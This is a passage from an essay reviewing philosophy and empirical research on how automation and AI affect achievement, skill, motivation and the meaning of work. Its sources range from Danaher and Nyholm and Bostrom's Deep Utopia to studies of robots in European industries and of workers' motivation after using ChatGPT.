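However, *All Things Shining* may overstate how impressive the old navigator was. *Being where?* (2026), a philosophical review of research on GPS, argues that people's memory for places was always more of a patchwork than a detailed map. Some people stop engaging with their surroundings altogether and leave everything to the device, but others make it part of an expert practice and gain new abilities.

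The argument also supports having some demanding skill rather than keeping any particular one. If the driver studies Portuguese seriously, she will start to hear differences between vowels that once sounded the same. That would answer Dreyfus and Kelly quite well in the case of GPS, which takes over only one skill, but less well in the case of AI, which can also translate Portuguese.

### The achievement gap

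Someone might enjoy using a skill and still feel that the result is no longer her doing. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that automation makes this more common. They judge an achievement by four things: how valuable the result is, how far it was due to the person rather than luck, how much commitment it took, and whether she acted voluntarily. None of these is decisive alone. An opera Mozart wrote with little effort could still be a great achievement, and so could a marathon run at gunpoint.

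Automation can reduce the first three even when workers keep their jobs. Some end up maintaining machines, and Danaher and Nyholm compare them to the road crew who set up equipment for a concert. Others carry out a machine's plans, like an Amazon warehouse worker who collects orders along a route an algorithm chose. That worker may run around all day, but Danaher and Nyholm argue that effort counts for less when it goes into a less valuable part of the work.

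People who design the product and direct the machines keep most of their achievement, but there may be few such jobs. Even these people can lose some of their achievement. The programmers who built AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol at Go, could not take credit for its individual moves, because it had learned to play in ways that surprised them.

Scripter (2024) objects in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* that the thesis is ambiguous, and that its weak version claims only that automation may cause such gaps. A person with a gap in one part of a job may still achieve more in another part, or in another job. A scientist who directs an AI model to a new drug contributes a smaller share of the result, but the result is more valuable than what she could have produced alone. Danaher and Nyholm recommend weighing all four factors together but offer no scale for doing so, and it isn't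 obvious that her achievement has shrunk.

There is also a limit to how much an achievement gap should count. When the AI finds a patient's adenoma, the patient has no reason to mind that the doctor deserves less credit. The doctor's loss is real, but few people would want a hospital to switch off a useful tool to prevent it.

Employers could instead try to compensate with other things that make work meaningful, such as good company, independence and the chance to master something new. Danaher and Nyholm think this could feel empty if the work itself has become trivial. A legal secretary who only staples papers together may like her colleagues and set her own hours but still wonder what the point of her job is.

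### Difficulty that people choose

People can also achieve things when nobody needs the result. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but she uses a club because she wants the difficulty. Suits imagined a world in which machines met every need and argued that people there would spend their time on games. Even carpentry would be a game, since anyone who wanted a house could have one without building it.

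In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher considered whether people should try to stay useful by merging with machines. He preferred a future in which people stop competing with machines and find their challenges in games and other invented worlds.

This seems to conflict with his and Nyholm's claim that nobody earns more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. A man who hops to work on one leg, for example, hasn't achieved more than his colleagues. But they do count Lee Sedol's victories at Go as achievements, because they think winning took praiseworthy excellence even though it made the world neither better nor worse. The rules of Go are as unnecessary as hopping to work, but they give people many more ways to excel.

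In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a future where AI can do almost everything better than people can. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and thinks people could cope with it by developing a culture of hobbies, arts, sport and conversation. "Deep redundancy" is worse because activities outside paid work could lose their point too. Exercise would be pointless if tiny robots could condition a person's body overnight, and so would study if AI could put the knowledge directly into a person's brain.

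One of Bostrom's answers is "artificial purpose", challenges that AI designs for people to tackle. Sports and games would also survive. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* gives the example of Everest, which people still want to climb even though they could pay a helicopter pilot to take them up.

#### Chess and Lee Sedol

People have kept playing chess even though computers now play it better. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat any human player. Yet Chess.com, a website for playing online, passed 100 million registered accounts in 2022. The rules forbid outside help, so the game is as hard as ever, and an amateur can still find an opponent at her own level. She was never going to be the best player in the world, so it makes little difference to her whether the best player is a person or a program.

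Astral Codex Ten doubts that sport would survive every kind of progress. If scientists could calculate exactly how much a weightlifter would lift next year from her genes and training, a contest would hold little interest. Chess programs haven't made chess uninteresting in this way, because they can show spectators the best move but can't predict whether a nervous player with two minutes left will find it.

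Lee Sedol reacted very differently from the amateurs. He had won 18 world titles when AlphaGo beat him four games to one in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, telling reporters that he could not be at the top even if he became the number one. He had lost the chance to be the best, which mattered to him and which no choice of rules could restore. He could still play superbly, and the game was as hard as before. His skill was also as useful as before, because nobody had ever needed a game of Go the way people need a taxi.

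His case shows that chosen difficulty doesn't satisfy everyone, but it is little evidence of how common his reaction is. He kept playing for more than three and a half years after the match and stopped at 36, when he was older than most top players, so he may have had other reasons to stop. Many professionals carried on, and their play improved as they studied with the programs. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom Danaher and Nyholm quote, thought that AlphaGo's victory "did not feel like a win for humanity". Spectators might feel that loss too, though it doesn't seem to have put many people off playing.

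### Being useful to other people

Chess is a favourable test because amateurs play it for its own sake. A translator whose clients have switched to AI can still translate poems in the evening and find it as absorbing as ever. But if she was proud of helping families deal with hospitals, translating poems doesn't replace that. She would also need another income and some free time.

Suits himself saw a problem with a life made up only of games. Near the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which people in utopia learn that everything they do is a game. They decide that such lives are hardly worth living, because they had wanted to believe that somebody needed what they made, such as a house.

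Some of Bostrom's answers are better than others. According to Hammerton, he accepts that life in deep utopia would have no meaning under a leading theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz. That theory requires people to produce something of value. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and asks why that shouldn't be enough. He also thinks such lives would contain enough beauty and pleasure to make up for a shortage of meaning. Hammerton objects that this conclusion needs an account of how to weigh pleasure against meaning, which Bostrom doesn't supply.

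He also suggests that people could create needs for one another. For example, one person could promise to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb would spare someone sadness. Astral Codex Ten calls this a little gimmicky, which seems fair, since the first person could simply not make the promise. A more natural version is a sports team whose town cares whether it wins.

The most convincing answer is what Bostrom calls the "gift of purpose", which Arena Magazine describes as coming from a friend who needs a particular person to do something for them. When the driver's sister is ill, she wants the driver to visit, and a better conversationalist wouldn't do instead. Skill isn't the main reason she wants the visit, so AI can't make this kind of usefulness obsolete by being more skilful.

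People can still give up meaning in their lives by handing personal tasks to AI. The Humanist argues that losing a sense of direction leaves a person's humanity intact, but that AI models are now answering messages from friends and lovers and choosing children's Christmas presents. A child may like a present chosen by AI just as much, but part of a present's value is that a parent thought about what the child would like. A parent who leaves that thinking to AI gives up a task that nobody else could do for them.

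This kind of usefulness mostly exists between people who know one another. At work, people mainly serve strangers, who usually care more about the result than about who produced it. If AI took over most of that work, people could still matter a great deal to their families and friends, but someone with few of either would lose much more than someone with many.

#### What happens to people without work

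Research on unemployment offers some evidence about what people lose when nobody needs their work. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where almost everyone had depended on a textile factory that had closed. The villagers had far more free time than before, but they borrowed only about half as many books from the library. This is a counterexample to the idea that people put freed time to new uses, although the villagers were also very poor, and worry and hunger may have made them less inclined to read.

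To separate purpose from money, researchers need people whose work situation changes while their income stays much the same. In 2014, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb studied people in Germany who went directly from long-term unemployment into retirement. These people became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, though they were no more useful to an employer than before. Life satisfaction changed little among people who retired from a job. Being without work seems to hurt partly because others expect people of working age to have a job, and retirement removes that expectation.

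This partly supports Bostrom. If most people stopped working at once, nobody would feel they had fallen short of everyone else, and retired people show that a life without employment can be good. But most retired people can look back on decades of work. If AI displaces some workers while their neighbours keep their jobs, those workers will be more like the unemployed than the retired.

Some people also value meaning at work enough to accept lower pay for it. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) cites a study by Hu and Hirsch in which people would accept an average salary of $32,666 for a meaningful job but wanted $52,498 for a meaningless one. It also cites a German experiment in which meaningful work lowered the pay people would accept only among those who said that meaning was very important to them.

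### Robots and meaningful work in Europe

Nikolova and colleagues studied whether automation makes work less meaningful for people who still have jobs. They used surveys of workers in 14 industries and 20 European countries from 2010, 2015 and 2021, and data on how many industrial robots each industry had recently added per 10,000 workers. Something else about an industry might affect both its use of robots and how its workers feel about their work, so they predicted each industry's robot use from robot use in the same industry in other countries.

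| What workers reported | Estimated change when robot adoption doubles |
|---|---|
| Meaning: doing useful and fulfilling work | −0.9% |
| Autonomy: choosing the order, speed and methods of their work | −1.0% |
| Competence: having the right skills and learning new things | −0.6% |
| Relatedness: having help and support from colleagues and managers | −0.3% |

The results for competence and relatedness were less consistent when the researchers changed their methods. Even the first two effects are small, and Nikolova and colleagues probably overestimate the effect of a large increase in robots. They calculate that food industry workers would find their work 6.8% less meaningful if their industry had as many robots per worker as the car industry, which has about 8.5 times as many. They get this figure by multiplying 0.9% by 7.5. But their model works much like a logarithm, so each doubling has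 about the same effect, and 8.5 times as many robots is only about three doublings. That implies a fall of 2% or 3%, which is little more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

On the other hand, the researchers didn't know which of the workers actually worked with robots. If only a few in each industry did, the effect on those few could be much larger than the average. The surveys also left out anyone who had lost their job to a robot and not found another.

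People with repetitive tasks lost autonomy, while people who worked with computers did not seem to. But the sense that work was meaningful declined by about the same amount regardless of people's tasks, education, age or sex, and whether or not they worked with computers. Nikolova and colleagues suggest that people may find meaning in the goals they pursue at work, not in the tasks themselves. If so, giving workers more control over their day won't necessarily restore the meaning.

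The study provides little evidence on whether people get used to the change. Robots had similar effects on new and long-serving employees, but each survey questioned different people, so the data can't show whether individuals adjusted. In 2021, robots were associated with more autonomy instead of less. Workers may have learned to use them to their advantage by then, but 54% of that year's sample had degrees, compared with about 30% in the earlier surveys.

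Averages like these can also hide opposite experiences within the same workplace. Nikolova and colleagues describe a study by Barrett and colleagues of a hospital pharmacy that installed a robot to dispense drugs. The pharmacists got medicines faster and had more time to advise patients, which made their work more interesting. The assistants, who had known where every medicine belonged, now only loaded the robot, following its instructions on where to put each item. The technicians had done much the same work as the assistants, but their standing rose because the robot often got stuck and only they were allowed to fix it, even though some assistants knew how.

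The assistants' trouble was that the pharmacy had stopped using their skill, which they still had, at least at first. The technicians gained because of a rule about who could touch the machine. So how managers shared out the remaining work partly determined whether a worker ended up with an achievement gap or a better job.

### Motivation after working with AI

The European data cover machines that mostly move objects, and they end before ChatGPT was released. Generative AI has been studied in short experiments, including four that Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues ran in 2025 with more than 3,500 people in total. The tasks included writing a Facebook post, an email and a performance review (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*). Some people used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone.

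The first group produced better work with ChatGPT. Their performance reviews, for example, were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone. But when they moved to the second task, their intrinsic motivation, or interest in the work for its own sake, fell by an average of 11%, and their boredom rose by 20%. The motivation of people who had worked alone throughout stayed fairly steady. These figures come from *Research*, the researchers' own article for managers on the American Association for Physician Leadership's website.

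This matters for the argument that people adapt, because the second task was the kind of work people are supposed to turn to once AI has saved them effort. It was a different task that they did themselves, and they found it duller than they might have without the AI.

The cause of the lower motivation is less clear. Working alone on the second task may have felt tedious after using ChatGPT, as Liu, Christian and colleagues suggested about people who lost their AI partway through a set of fraction problems. This seems likelier than the researchers' explanation, which is that AI takes over the most stimulating parts of a task and makes people feel less in control. People regained their sense of control on the second task, yet their motivation was lower there. And if ChatGPT had made the first task dull, the second should have been a welcome change. This effect might disappear within an hour,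 or it might return every time someone switches between the two ways of working.

How people divide a task with AI seems to affect how satisfying and meaningful they find it. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that people who play a passive part in the early, creative stage can become less satisfied and produce worse work. Good writers may suffer more than weak ones when using AI excludes them from that stage. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research in which employees found work with AI more meaningful when they took part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* reports that working with AI can make employees somewhat more engaged, partly because they find the work more meaningful.

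Wu, Liu and colleagues therefore advise managers to let AI draft an outline and leave the personal judgements to the employee, and to alternate work with AI and work without it. This advice makes sense as long as people do their part at least as well as AI would. If AI becomes better at the judgements too, an employer who still leaves them to people will be paying to keep employees satisfied, which a few firms may choose to do. Those employees may enjoy the work as much as before, but, like the people in Suits's utopia, they will doubt whether anybody needs it.
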